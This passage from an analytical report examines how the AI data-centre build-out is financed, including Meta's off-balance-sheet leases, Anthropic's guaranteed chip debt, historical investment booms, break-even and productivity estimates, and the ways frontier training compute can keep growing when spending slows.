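Meta will be the only tenant. It has arranged five four-year leases, starting in 2029, and Beignet will use the rent to repay its lenders. Meta can leave part or all of the site whenever a lease comes up for renewal. Beignet would then put the property up for sale, and if it sold for less than an agreed minimum, Meta would pay the difference. *Writing · AI / Automation / Tech* (2026), a personal blog, adds that this guarantee has a cap, declines over time and covers only the first 16 years.

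Suppose Beignet still owes $20 billion when Meta leaves, the guaranteed minimum is also $20 billion, and the site sells for $12 billion. Meta would pay the $8 billion difference and the lenders would recover everything, but Blue Owl and Meta would lose whatever their shares in the venture were worth. If the cap limited Meta's payment to $5 billion, the lenders would lose $3 billion. They would lose more if Meta could not pay.

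Meta therefore still bears much of the risk, although Beignet's debt is not on Meta's balance sheet. Under American accounting rules, Meta did not have to record the future leases or the guarantee as liabilities when it signed the deal. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that either the leases or the guarantee will certainly cost Meta money, because it must either renew the leases or leave.

Beignet pays 6.58 per cent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. One percentage point on $27 billion is $270 million a year, and Van Nieuwerburgh puts the extra cost at more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. Meta pays this through higher rent. In return, it protects its credit rating and continues to look like a software company to investors, which Van Nieuwerburgh thinks is worth far more than the extra interest. Paying the higher rate therefore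 does not show that Meta had run out of ordinary credit.

### Borrowing against chips

AI developers such as Anthropic have shorter financial records than the hyperscalers, so they often need a stronger company to guarantee their payments. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's computing plans. Most of it, $34.5 billion, is for a special-purpose vehicle that buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The investors release the money in stages as the equipment arrives.

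If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the systems, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. Broadcom also protects $30 billion of the debt against losses, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and are repaid last. They receive 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on the largest protected portion. If Anthropic defaulted while the full $34.5 billion was outstanding and the equipment sold for $10 billion, Broadcom would owe about $20 billion and the unprotected lenders would lose the whole $4.5 billion.

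Five data-centre projects for Anthropic raised another $15.2 billion. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack cannot pay.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, mainly because Anthropic announced the building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and investors arranged much of the debt before revenue surged. The timing of the largest deal weakens this argument. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* dates the chip financing to June 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than $47 billion. Negotiations probably began earlier, but the lenders could see much of the growth before they committed. The deal suggests that investors will finance a fast-growing developer with a strong guarantor, but it is weaker evidence that they would finance any developer.

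Supplier guarantees also concentrate risk. Broadcom and Google earn money when Anthropic uses more of their chips, so a fall in demand for AI would reduce their income just as the guarantees came due. Nvidia made a similar promise in September 2025, in a $6.3 billion deal to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell. Chicago Booth warns that nobody can measure this kind of support reliably. Lenders face a separate risk if a tenant leaves early. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026), from an association of property investors, reports that chips are losing value faster than their leases run out, which leaves lenders with poor collateral.

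### How much the build-out could cost

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a data centre for AI costs about $41 billion per gigawatt. The figure comes from a 200-megawatt site with $5.6 billion of computing equipment, a $2.2 billion building and $0.4 billion of power infrastructure. In the central scenario, American developers complete 183 gigawatts from 2025 to 2032, which would cost $7.5 trillion at that price. They would also spend about $2.8 trillion on projects due to be finished after 2032. The total of $10.3 trillion averages 3.63 per cent of GDP a year.

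The $10.3 trillion total is a scenario based on planned projects, and many plans fail. It already assumes that developers will never complete another 227 gigawatts of planned capacity. The total also depends on what is counted, and the March draft put it at $8.2 trillion, or 2.8 per cent of GDP. Spending in 2025 and 2026 came to roughly $1.2 trillion, even if all the hyperscalers' investment is counted as American. Reaching $10.3 trillion would therefore take about $1.5 trillion a year from 2027 to 2032, as much as TrendForce expects nine companies to spend worldwide in 2027.

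In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues gave a far lower projection, based on forecasts from 2025. They expected yearly American spending on data centres to rise by between $100 billion and $225 billion over five years, reaching 0.8 to 1.3 per cent of GDP. The hyperscalers' worldwide capital expenditure has since risen by about $400 billion in a single year. That figure includes foreign sites and other purchases, but the BIS range still looks too low. Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario could still be too high, because it requires the companies to sustain exceptional spending for six more years.

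### Canals, railways, electricity and telecoms

Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the AI build-out would take a larger yearly share of GDP than any earlier American infrastructure boom. The table compares it with the railway, electricity and telecom booms. The electricity share comes from the March draft, and the other two come from the September paper, as reported in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

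| Boom | Average yearly share of GDP | Yearly shares added up | Life of main assets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1870 to 1890 | 2.24% | 47% | Decades | Crash in 1873; many bankruptcies in the 1890s |
| Electricity, 1905 to 1925 | 1.1% | 23% | Decades | Large utility groups collapsed in the 1930s |
| Telecoms, 1996 to 2003 | 1.10% | 9% | Decades for cables, less for electronics | Crash; most fibre unused in 2002 |
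| AI scenario, 2025 to 2032 | 3.63% | 29% | About 6 years for servers, 7 to 40 for data centres | Unknown |

The AI boom ranks first by yearly average partly because the scenario covers only eight years. Over 21 years, railway investment totalled 47 per cent of a year's GDP, compared with 29 per cent in the AI scenario. Van Nieuwerburgh has said that the historical figures were calculated on different bases, so small differences between them mean little.

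Estimates for railways vary especially widely, from a little over 2 per cent of GDP to about 6 per cent. The low figures are averages over long periods. The March draft gives 2.4 per cent for 1865 to 1890, and the September paper gives 2.24 per cent for 1870 to 1890. Van Nieuwerburgh says the September figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The 6 per cent often quoted for American railways usually refers to a peak. If spending in the busiest year was twice the average and rolling stock added a quarter, an average of 2.24 per cent would imply a peak of 5.6 per cent. Some high figures are for Britain, where companies spent roughly £44 million on railways in 1847, at the height of the railway mania, or 6 to 7 per cent of national income.

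Hyperscaler spending of 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2026 is above the average for railways but less than half the highest estimates of the railway peak. Telecom figures also differ depending on whether they measure a peak or an average. Wachter and Wachter put the late 1990s peak at about 1.5 per cent, while Van Nieuwerburgh's average is 1.10 per cent.

AI looks smaller in the BIS study because the study measures how much investment rose during each boom, not total investment. By that measure, AI investment had risen by about 1 per cent of GDP, as much as in the American shale oil boom and half as much as in the dot-com boom. Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom were more than five times as large as the AI boom. But the study used data from 2025, before the hyperscalers roughly doubled their spending.

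Canals are harder to compare, because American states borrowed much of the money for them. Several states defaulted in the early 1840s, after the canal mania of the 1830s. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* lists the canal mania, the British railway mania, the 1920s and the dot-com boom as cases where excessive investment led to a market correction. The list is not evidence of how often large investment booms end badly, because people remember these episodes mainly for their bad endings.

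The earlier booms left assets that stayed usable until demand caught up. Only 2.7 per cent of American fibre-optic lines were in use in 2002, but the cables were still usable when internet traffic grew. Unused AI chips would lose most of their value within a few years, although the buildings and power connections would last longer. Computing equipment makes up about $28 billion of the cost of each gigawatt, or two-thirds of the original investment. Railway companies also had to maintain their networks, but they did not have to replace that large a share every six years. If computing equipment lasts six years, replacing it costs about $4.7 billion a year per gigawatt. For 183 gigawatts, the cost is more than $850 billion a year, or 2.7 per cent of today's GDP, without adding any capacity.

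### What would stop the funding

Borrowing can cover a gap between capital expenditure and cash flow for a while, but the gap can grow much faster than either. If the hyperscalers' operating cash flow reached $900 billion in 2027 and they spent the $1.09 trillion that Wachter and Wachter estimate, they would need $190 billion from elsewhere. If cash flow then grew 15 per cent and capital expenditure grew 50 per cent, the gap in 2028 would be about $600 billion, more than a quarter of the $2.2 trillion that private credit funds manage. Bond markets are much larger, but few borrowers have ever needed that much new money every year.

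Shareholders might object to the spending before lenders do. Amazon's shares fell 7 per cent in after-hours trading when it reported its third-quarter results, even though cloud sales had grown 39 per cent. Alphabet's shares also dropped sharply after it reported slower growth than analysts expected and heavier cash use. The largest companies could respond by investing less. If Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta just stopped increasing their capital expenditure, growth in their other income would gradually restore their free cash flow. Managers and shareholders are more likely than banks to limit these companies' spending.

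Smaller companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and data-centre companies such as CoreWeave, depend more on outside money than the hyperscalers do, and lenders may stop offering it if they doubt that customers will pay enough for AI. Higher interest rates alone would probably not stop investment, since an extra percentage point on $600 billion of debt costs $6 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2026. It would be more serious if lenders lost confidence in the collateral or the guarantors, because they could then refuse to finance new projects at any reasonable rate.

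Current loan prices show little sign of such a refusal. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds charged AI-related borrowers 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charged others. Lenders therefore seem to consider AI companies about as risky as their other borrowers, while share prices reflect expectations of exceptional profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating future earnings.

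A few failures could spread quickly because the same companies are tenants, suppliers, investors and guarantors in many of the deals. Aldasoro and colleagues found that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average in the year after earlier investment booms ended. The slowdown was largest after the dot-com boom, although that boom was small relative to GDP.

Construction delays can reduce spending even when money is available. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity. Existing contracts, however, would keep companies spending even if investors turned against the boom. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and had another $152 billion of obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Together these are more than five times its planned capital expenditure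 for the year.

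## Whether the returns can justify the spending

Investors have reason to keep paying for AI equipment only while they expect it to earn back its cost before it wears out. How quickly it must do so depends heavily on how long the chips last. AI developers' revenue is still far too low to justify the spending, but it could reach the required level within a few years if it keeps growing at its recent rate.

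### The break-even test

An investor who buys a machine bears two yearly costs: the return the money could have earned elsewhere, and the value the machine loses as it ages. The purchase is worthwhile if the extra profit it brings in each year, before subtracting depreciation, is at least

K × (r + δ)

K is the price of the equipment, r is the required yearly return and δ is the share of its value that the equipment loses in a year. Wachter and Wachter assume that r is 15 per cent after inflation and that δ is 25 per cent, which corresponds to a working life of four years.

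Suppose companies own $1 trillion of AI equipment and replace it as it wears out. Suppose also that they require a 15 per cent return and keep half of the revenue after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs.

| Life of equipment | Yearly depreciation | Required return | Profit needed | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $333 billion | $150 billion | $483 billion | $967 billion |
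| 4 years | $250 billion | $150 billion | $400 billion | $800 billion |
| 6 years | $167 billion | $150 billion | $317 billion | $633 billion |

If the chips last six years instead of three, companies need about a third less revenue. With a four-year life, a required return of 10 per cent would lower the revenue needed from $800 billion to $700 billion, and a margin of 70 per cent would lower it to about $570 billion.

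Chip life matters less for a whole data centre than for the chips alone, because about a third of the cost is for buildings and power connections. If these last 20 years, $1 trillion of data centres has to earn a yearly profit of $389 billion if the chips last three years, or $278 billion if they last six.

Nobody knows yet how long today's AI chips will be worth running. Before 2022, large technology firms usually spread the cost of servers over three or four years. Microsoft and Alphabet then switched to six years, which reduced Alphabet's reported depreciation in 2023 by $3.9 billion. In February 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of development in AI. Wachter and Wachter mention estimates that heavily used AI chips last only two or three years.

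Falling prices are one reason to expect chips to have short useful lives. At the recent rate of improvement, the same computing speed costs a third less a year later. A shortage can keep rents for old chips high for a while, but a lender cannot count on one lasting six years.

### What the investment implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter assume that companies expect at least to break even on their spending, and calculate how productive AI would have to become for that expectation to be correct. Economists call this approach revealed preference because it involves inferring what people believe from what they do.

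The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each addition of equipment raises a sector's output by less than the one before, so companies stop buying when the last dollar of equipment earns just enough to cover r + δ. If productivity doubles, the amount of equipment worth owning also doubles. The growth in the stock of equipment therefore shows how large a rise in productivity companies expect.

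The five hyperscalers invested $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced the quarter of their equipment that wore out each year, they owned $620 billion of it. Their actual and forecast investment from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion. In the simplest version of the model, companies expand their stock by a factor m in the first year and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three:

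620 × (0.25 + m − 1 + 3 × 0.25 × m) = 2,452

This gives m = 2.7, so productivity in the AI sector has to rise about 2.7-fold. The required return cancels out, but the result depends on the assumed depreciation rate. With depreciation of 15 per cent a year, m is 2.2.

The timing of the investment points to a larger rise, because companies will spend most of the money in 2026 and 2027 and less of the equipment will have worn out by the end of the period. Applying 25 per cent depreciation to the yearly figures gives a stock of about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2027, 3.5 times the original. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that later spending implies a bigger productivity gain.

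In the model, the AI sector produced about 3 per cent of GDP before the boom. If it grows 2.7-fold, it adds about 5 per cent to GDP. Wachter and Wachter then include two more possible breakthroughs of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50 per cent chance.

| Further breakthroughs | Assumed chance | Extra GDP growth by 2030 | AI share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
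|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5 points | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20 points | 19% | $1.2 trillion |
| Two | 25% | 58 points | 39% | $3.2 trillion |

Only the 5-point estimate comes from the investment data. The higher estimates depend on the probability of further breakthroughs, which Wachter and Wachter set at 50 per cent to represent the greatest possible uncertainty.

The investment up to 2027 pays off even in the scenario without further breakthroughs, but spending could still fall sharply afterwards. In that scenario, companies then only need to replace equipment as it wears out, and their yearly investment falls to $441 billion, 42 per cent below the 2026 forecast.

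The method measures what managers believe, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter note that the productivity gain is visible in investment data but not yet in productivity data. They write that if it never arrives, the build-out will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

### A much lower estimate from counting tasks

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment, by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over in that time, roughly 5 per cent, by an average cost saving of roughly 15 per cent.

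A gain of 0.7 per cent would be worth about $220 billion a year in today's American economy. That is less than the profit needed on $1 trillion of equipment, even if the equipment lasts six years. If Acemoglu is right, AI companies can break even only by earning much of their money abroad or taking it from other businesses. An AI service that replaces an existing software subscription, for instance, can bring in a lot of revenue without making the economy much more productive.

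Acemoglu multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the cost saving on that work, so a 5 per cent gain would require AI to cut costs by 30 per cent on a sixth of all work. This gain is only roughly comparable with Wachter and Wachter's 5 percentage points, which are growth in GDP and include the output from the additional equipment.

The estimates differ so much because they start from different assumptions. Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies spending the money are right on average about its returns. Acemoglu assumes that AI will do a limited set of existing tasks more cheaply, and that evidence from early tools is a good guide to the next ten years. His assumptions leave out most of the gains from faster research. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI already appears to be speeding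 up research. One of their examples is the solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore probably too low, but mathematical results do not show how much customers will pay.

### How much training a profit-seeking developer should buy

A developer also has to decide how much of its budget to spend on training. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, analyse this choice for a developer without competitors. A larger model trained on more data can do harder tasks, so it attracts more customers and can command a higher price, but it also costs more to train and run. The developer's profit is

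p × t − (6nd + 2nt) ÷ E

Here t is the number of tokens sold, p is the price per token, n is the number of parameters, d is the number of training tokens and E is the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Training takes 6nd FLOP and serving customers takes 2nt FLOP. The developer should keep enlarging the model until the last dollar spent on training earns back only a dollar.

The best training budget depends on how much more customers will pay for a better model. Hao and Merrill calculate upper limits on how fast a profit-maximising developer would increase its training spending, assuming that chip performance per dollar improves by 37 per cent a year and that better algorithms triple efficiency each year. If the price customers will pay rises in proportion to quality, spending would grow at most 7.6-fold a year. If the price rises only by a fixed amount each time quality doubles, it would grow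 at most 4.1-fold a year.

These limits apply to dollars, so the relevant comparison is with growth in spending. Dividing the fivefold yearly growth in training compute by 1.37, the yearly growth in FLOP per dollar, gives spending growth of about 3.65-fold a year, which is below both limits. Hao and Merrill compare the limits with the growth in FLOP instead, and so conclude that growth is too fast in the second case.

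Spending that stays below an upper limit can still be unprofitable, and Hao and Merrill think the true limits may be lower. If the price rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of quality, steady improvement adds a similar amount to the price each year, while training costs multiply and eventually outgrow revenue. Developers can sustain the current growth only if the price customers will pay rises almost in proportion to quality. If chips' performance per dollar stopped improving, spending would have to grow fivefold a year to maintain the trend in compute, which exceeds even the more generous 4.7-fold limit that would then apply.

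A shortage of training data would reverse the effect of cheaper chips. A developer with a fixed amount of data gains little from making its model larger than the data can support, so cheaper chips only reduce the cost of training a model of the right size. The theory also leaves out competition, which would push prices down, and the possibility that better models speed up AI research itself.

### Revenue and losses in late 2026

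OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $6.7 billion in the second and about 2.6 times as much as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Sales to businesses doubled during the quarter and now make up about half of revenue. But OpenAI's adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. This loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in company shares, according to a second 金融界 article, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

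OpenAI therefore lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, compared with about $1.50 in the previous quarter. Its revenue and loss add up to costs of $20.9 billion, up 24 per cent from the previous quarter, while revenue rose nearly 50 per cent. If both kept growing at those rates, revenue would overtake costs in about a year. One good quarter is weak evidence for this projection, especially since The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that it followed a period of slower growth.

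Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was about $17 billion, but Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. Anthropic includes everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, almost 60 per cent of its revenue, and it also had to pay its staff and its partners' share of sales.

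Annualised revenue, which scales a company's recent sales up to a full year, is less reliable than quarterly revenue. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI reported an annualised figure of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Different ways of counting partner sales may explain much of the difference.

### Effects on the wider economy

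*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses a Federal Reserve model to estimate how different the American economy would be without the boom. It finds that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment. Rising share prices also encourage people to spend more, and including this brings the effect to about 0.6 per cent.

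These estimates measure demand, not the returns on AI. A data centre that never earned any money would add as much to GDP during construction as a profitable one. To justify the investment, AI has to make its users more productive, and Furman calls the signs of this "debatable and not large".

Carollo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in mid-2026. AI use was growing rapidly, but most American firms used it lightly or not at all. Productivity growth had risen in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predated generative AI. They also examined whether cheaper models were taking customers from the leading developers. In a March 2026 poll, fewer than 6 per cent of consumers who used AI used open-source models. But these models were quickly gaining share on low-cost platforms popular with heavy users, which could eventually force the leading developers to cut prices.

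*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports a more optimistic view, based on the idea of a J-curve, in which a new technology lowers measured productivity while firms reorganise and raises it later. This could explain why the gains from AI are still hard to see. But weak productivity figures would also be expected if AI never delivered large gains, so they cannot yet show which explanation is right.

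### Why companies may invest too much

Each company can have good reason to invest even when the industry as a whole is spending too much. Suppose, as in Tullock's contest model, that five companies compete for profits worth $1 trillion, and that each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Each does best by spending $160 billion for a one-in-five chance, which is worth $200 billion. Together they spend $800 billion. If all five halved their budgets, each would have the same chance and together they would save $400 billion. But a company that cut its budget alone would mostly help its rivals.

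Rungcharoenkitkul's *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models AI investment as a race for a few dominant positions. It estimates that companies invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, and about three times as much where demand responds less to lower prices. In that case, extra capacity attracts few new customers, so a company that adds it mainly takes business from others. If the ratio is 1.5, a third of the investment is excessive. That would be about $250 billion of the $755 billion that the five hyperscalers are forecast to spend in 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. The ratio comes from a model fitted to company accounts and disclosed deals, and its reliability depends on how well that model describes the race.

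The race also makes a bust more likely. Companies commit money early to get a head start, before they know how much customers will pay. Many borrow or take stakes in one another to fund this spending. If revenue falls short, several may have to sell specialised hardware at once, when few others want it. The larger the boom has been, the larger their losses will be.

A race between companies weakens Wachter and Wachter's inference that they expect AI to become 2.7 times as productive, because they may instead be spending to beat each other. Wachter and Wachter tested this by treating each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity was still large, from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. Each company's spending could therefore make sense given its own expectations, but they cannot all be the only survivor.

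### The bubble argument and the reply from revenue growth

The argument that AI spending is a bubble rests on the gap between investment and revenue. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, the hyperscalers will own about $1.5 trillion more equipment at the end of 2027 than in 2022. If all of that equipment is for AI, lasts four years and earns a 50 per cent margin, it would need to generate about $1.2 trillion a year in extra revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that rate.

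Other sources of AI revenue include Microsoft's AI business, which was earning $37 billion a year by early 2026, and the extra advertising that Alphabet and Meta can sell by using AI. But part of Microsoft's figure is probably money that OpenAI pays for computing, so adding it to OpenAI's revenue would count some customers' payments twice. Even with a generous allowance for these sources, current revenue is several times too low to justify the spending.

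The case for the spending is that investors are paying for future revenue, and revenue is growing very fast. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach $1.2 trillion in about two and a half years, in early 2029. Chips bought in 2027 would still be in use then if they lasted four years. If revenue grew 1.5-fold a year, which would be exceptional for most large businesses, it would take about six years to reach that level, and companies would have to replace those chips before then. Whether the investment pays off therefore depends largely on how soon revenue growth slows.

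Growth usually slows as a company gets larger. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI also cut prices aggressively before its strong third quarter, and price cuts reduce the margin unless costs fall too. It also reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualised revenue. Investors at that valuation are relying on several more years of rapid growth. However, judging OpenAI only by its revenue a year earlier would have missed the 160 per cent rise that followed.

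Past investment booms offer evidence for both sides. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) quotes the BIS as saying that the canal, railway and internet booms ended in falling investment and recessions. Wachter and Wachter reply that American output per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910, during the railway era. Railway companies abandoned about 63 per cent of the track that existed at the network's peak, but mostly decades later, after cars and motorways had taken their traffic. A technology can make a country much richer even if many of its early investors lose money, particularly when competition passes the gains on to customers.

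AI could also work well and still disappoint investors. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) includes a scenario in which growth stalls because demand is too low to justify more capacity. The simulation has two types of household, which spend different shares of any extra income. If AI moved income from workers to shareholders who save more of it, companies could produce more but find fewer buyers.

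Furman estimates that if the data-centre boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. That would be far from a recession. But in the Federal Reserve model, a bust is roughly the boom in reverse, whereas Rungcharoenkitkul's network analysis suggests that stress at one firm could spread to others through their financial ties, so that a bust would do more harm than the boom did good. Forced sales would also make chips cheaper, so developers that still had money could train larger models on the same budget.

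## How compute can keep growing when budgets slow

The compute in the largest training run depends on how much AI computing capacity exists, what share of it one developer uses, how much of that share the developer devotes to the run, and how long the run lasts. The industry's spending directly affects only the total capacity, so a developer can keep training larger models for a while after capital expenditure levels off by increasing the other three. But the shares cannot exceed 100 per cent, and very long runs waste money, so growth eventually depends on cheaper chips or on buying more of them.

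### A larger share of the world's chips

The leading developers use a minority of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppliers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but data centres were probably running the equivalent of only 12 million to 16 million, because installation takes months.

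In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for five developers. The shares below assume that 16 million H100-equivalents were operating.

| Developer, December 2025 | H100-equivalents used | 90% confidence interval | Share of operating compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
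| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

The five add up to 38 per cent, or 51 per cent if only 12 million were operating. The rest served smaller developers, cloud customers and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Google and Meta, among other uses.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so they can expand by outbidding other users even if no new chips are made. In 2026 xAI, a rival developer now owned by Musk's rocket company SpaceX, agreed to rent to Anthropic some of the data centre capacity it had built to train frontier models. The deal covered all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2.

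OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025. Newer chips do more per watt, so its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Suppose two developers start with 20 per cent of the total and both rates continue. Their share grows by a factor of 4 ÷ 3 each year, so after t years it is

20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

This gives 41 per cent after two and a half years and passes 80 per cent just before the end of the fifth year. About nine months later, they would need every AI chip in the world. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 80 per cent in three years.

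After that, the two developers' compute could grow only as fast as the total. For it to keep quadrupling every year, the industry would have to sell four times as much compute each year as the year before. With price-performance improving by 49 per cent a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold annually (4 ÷ 1.49). From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about 60 per cent of today's American GDP. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

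Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to run out of room for growth sooner. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an August 2026 interview, he said they would take about 30 per cent of the compute added in 2026 and 40 to 50 per cent in 2027, and would control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. To reach a majority by then after taking no more than half of the additions in earlier years, they would have to take well over half of the compute added in 2028.

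### What the extra share costs

When a developer takes over existing chips, its own compute spending rises, though the industry's total spending need not. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026 and $5.6 billion in the second, or 48 per cent of its $11.6 billion revenue. In the third quarter, it spent nearly $10 billion, almost 60 per cent of revenue.

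Anthropic has also promised to spend far more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amended stock-market filing lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. The company must pay $70.7 billion of this in the year after September 2026, an average of $17.7 billion a quarter. About half of the total is due after 2030.

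Taking chips from other users also raises their price. Dylan Patel says compute usually costs $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt, but that SpaceX has charged $25 million to $40 million. Anthropic can afford this because it has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. He thinks the two developers would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to take 70 per cent or more of the compute added in 2028. Doubling the rent for the same chip would cancel about 21 months of improvement in price-performance.

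### More of a developer's chips in one run

A developer can also move chips it uses for research and for serving customers to its largest training run. In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in the developer's total compute began to slow.

Even when budgets slow, developers can increase training compute by devoting a larger share of their total compute to final training runs. OpenAI's final runs took less than 10 per cent of its R&D compute spending in 2024. Dylan Patel says Anthropic pre-trained Mythos, one of its most capable models, on less than 200 megawatts of chips for about two months, when the company had gigawatts available. Using a full gigawatt for the same time would multiply the compute by at least five, equal to a year of growth on the recent trend.

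But developers have reasons for keeping runs small. Linking chips at several sites is difficult, and larger runs would stop experiments that researchers use to find better methods. In *Compute Forecast*, written for the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) expected the leading developer to cut the share of its compute used for training runs from 40 per cent in 2026 to 20 per cent by late 2027. The share for experiments would rise from 6 to 35 per cent, because AI systems would do more of the research and need compute to test their ideas. If Dean is right, this source of growth will shrink at a time when developers need it.

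### Longer runs

The length of frontier training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that runs stop being worth extending at 8.6 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the trend continues, training runs will reach that length in May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

The limit exists because a developer largely commits to its chips and methods when a run starts. Suppose it wants the best possible model on a fixed date. Starting earlier gives more months of training, but with worse hardware and algorithms. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of L years achieves an amount of effective compute (compute adjusted for the quality of the methods) proportional to

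L × e^(−gL)

This is highest when L = 1 ÷ g. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold. So g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, and L is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

To finish on the same day, a run twice as long would have to start 8.6 months earlier, when the same money bought only 37 per cent as much effective compute per month. Its total would be 2 × 0.37, or 74 per cent, of the shorter run's. The developer would do better to use the chips for other work during those first 8.6 months.

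The best length for a training run depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. It would be about 12 months if their efficiency only doubled each year, and less than 6 months if it grew sixfold. A developer that could adopt new methods halfway through a run would have less reason to wait for them before starting. Epoch AI leaves out growth in budgets because engineers can similarly add new chips during a run.

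On this trend, the longest runs last about seven and a half months in December 2026, so extending them to the limit would add only about 15 per cent to their compute. Dylan Patel puts the pre-training of Mythos at two months, which suggests that some leading developers could extend their runs by more. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

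### Cheaper chips on a flat budget

Better chips let compute grow even if spending does not. Suppose the industry spends the same amount on chips every year and gets 100 units of compute in the first year. At the recent rate of improvement, it would get about 1.5 times as much each year as the year before, reaching 149 units in the second year and 493 in the fifth.

Total installed compute at first grows faster than annual purchases, because each purchase adds to chips that are still working. It rises from 100 units to 249, 471 and 802 over the first four years. If chips last four years, the first 100 units retire in the fifth year and the total reaches 1,195. After that, the total grows about 1.5-fold a year, the same rate as purchases.

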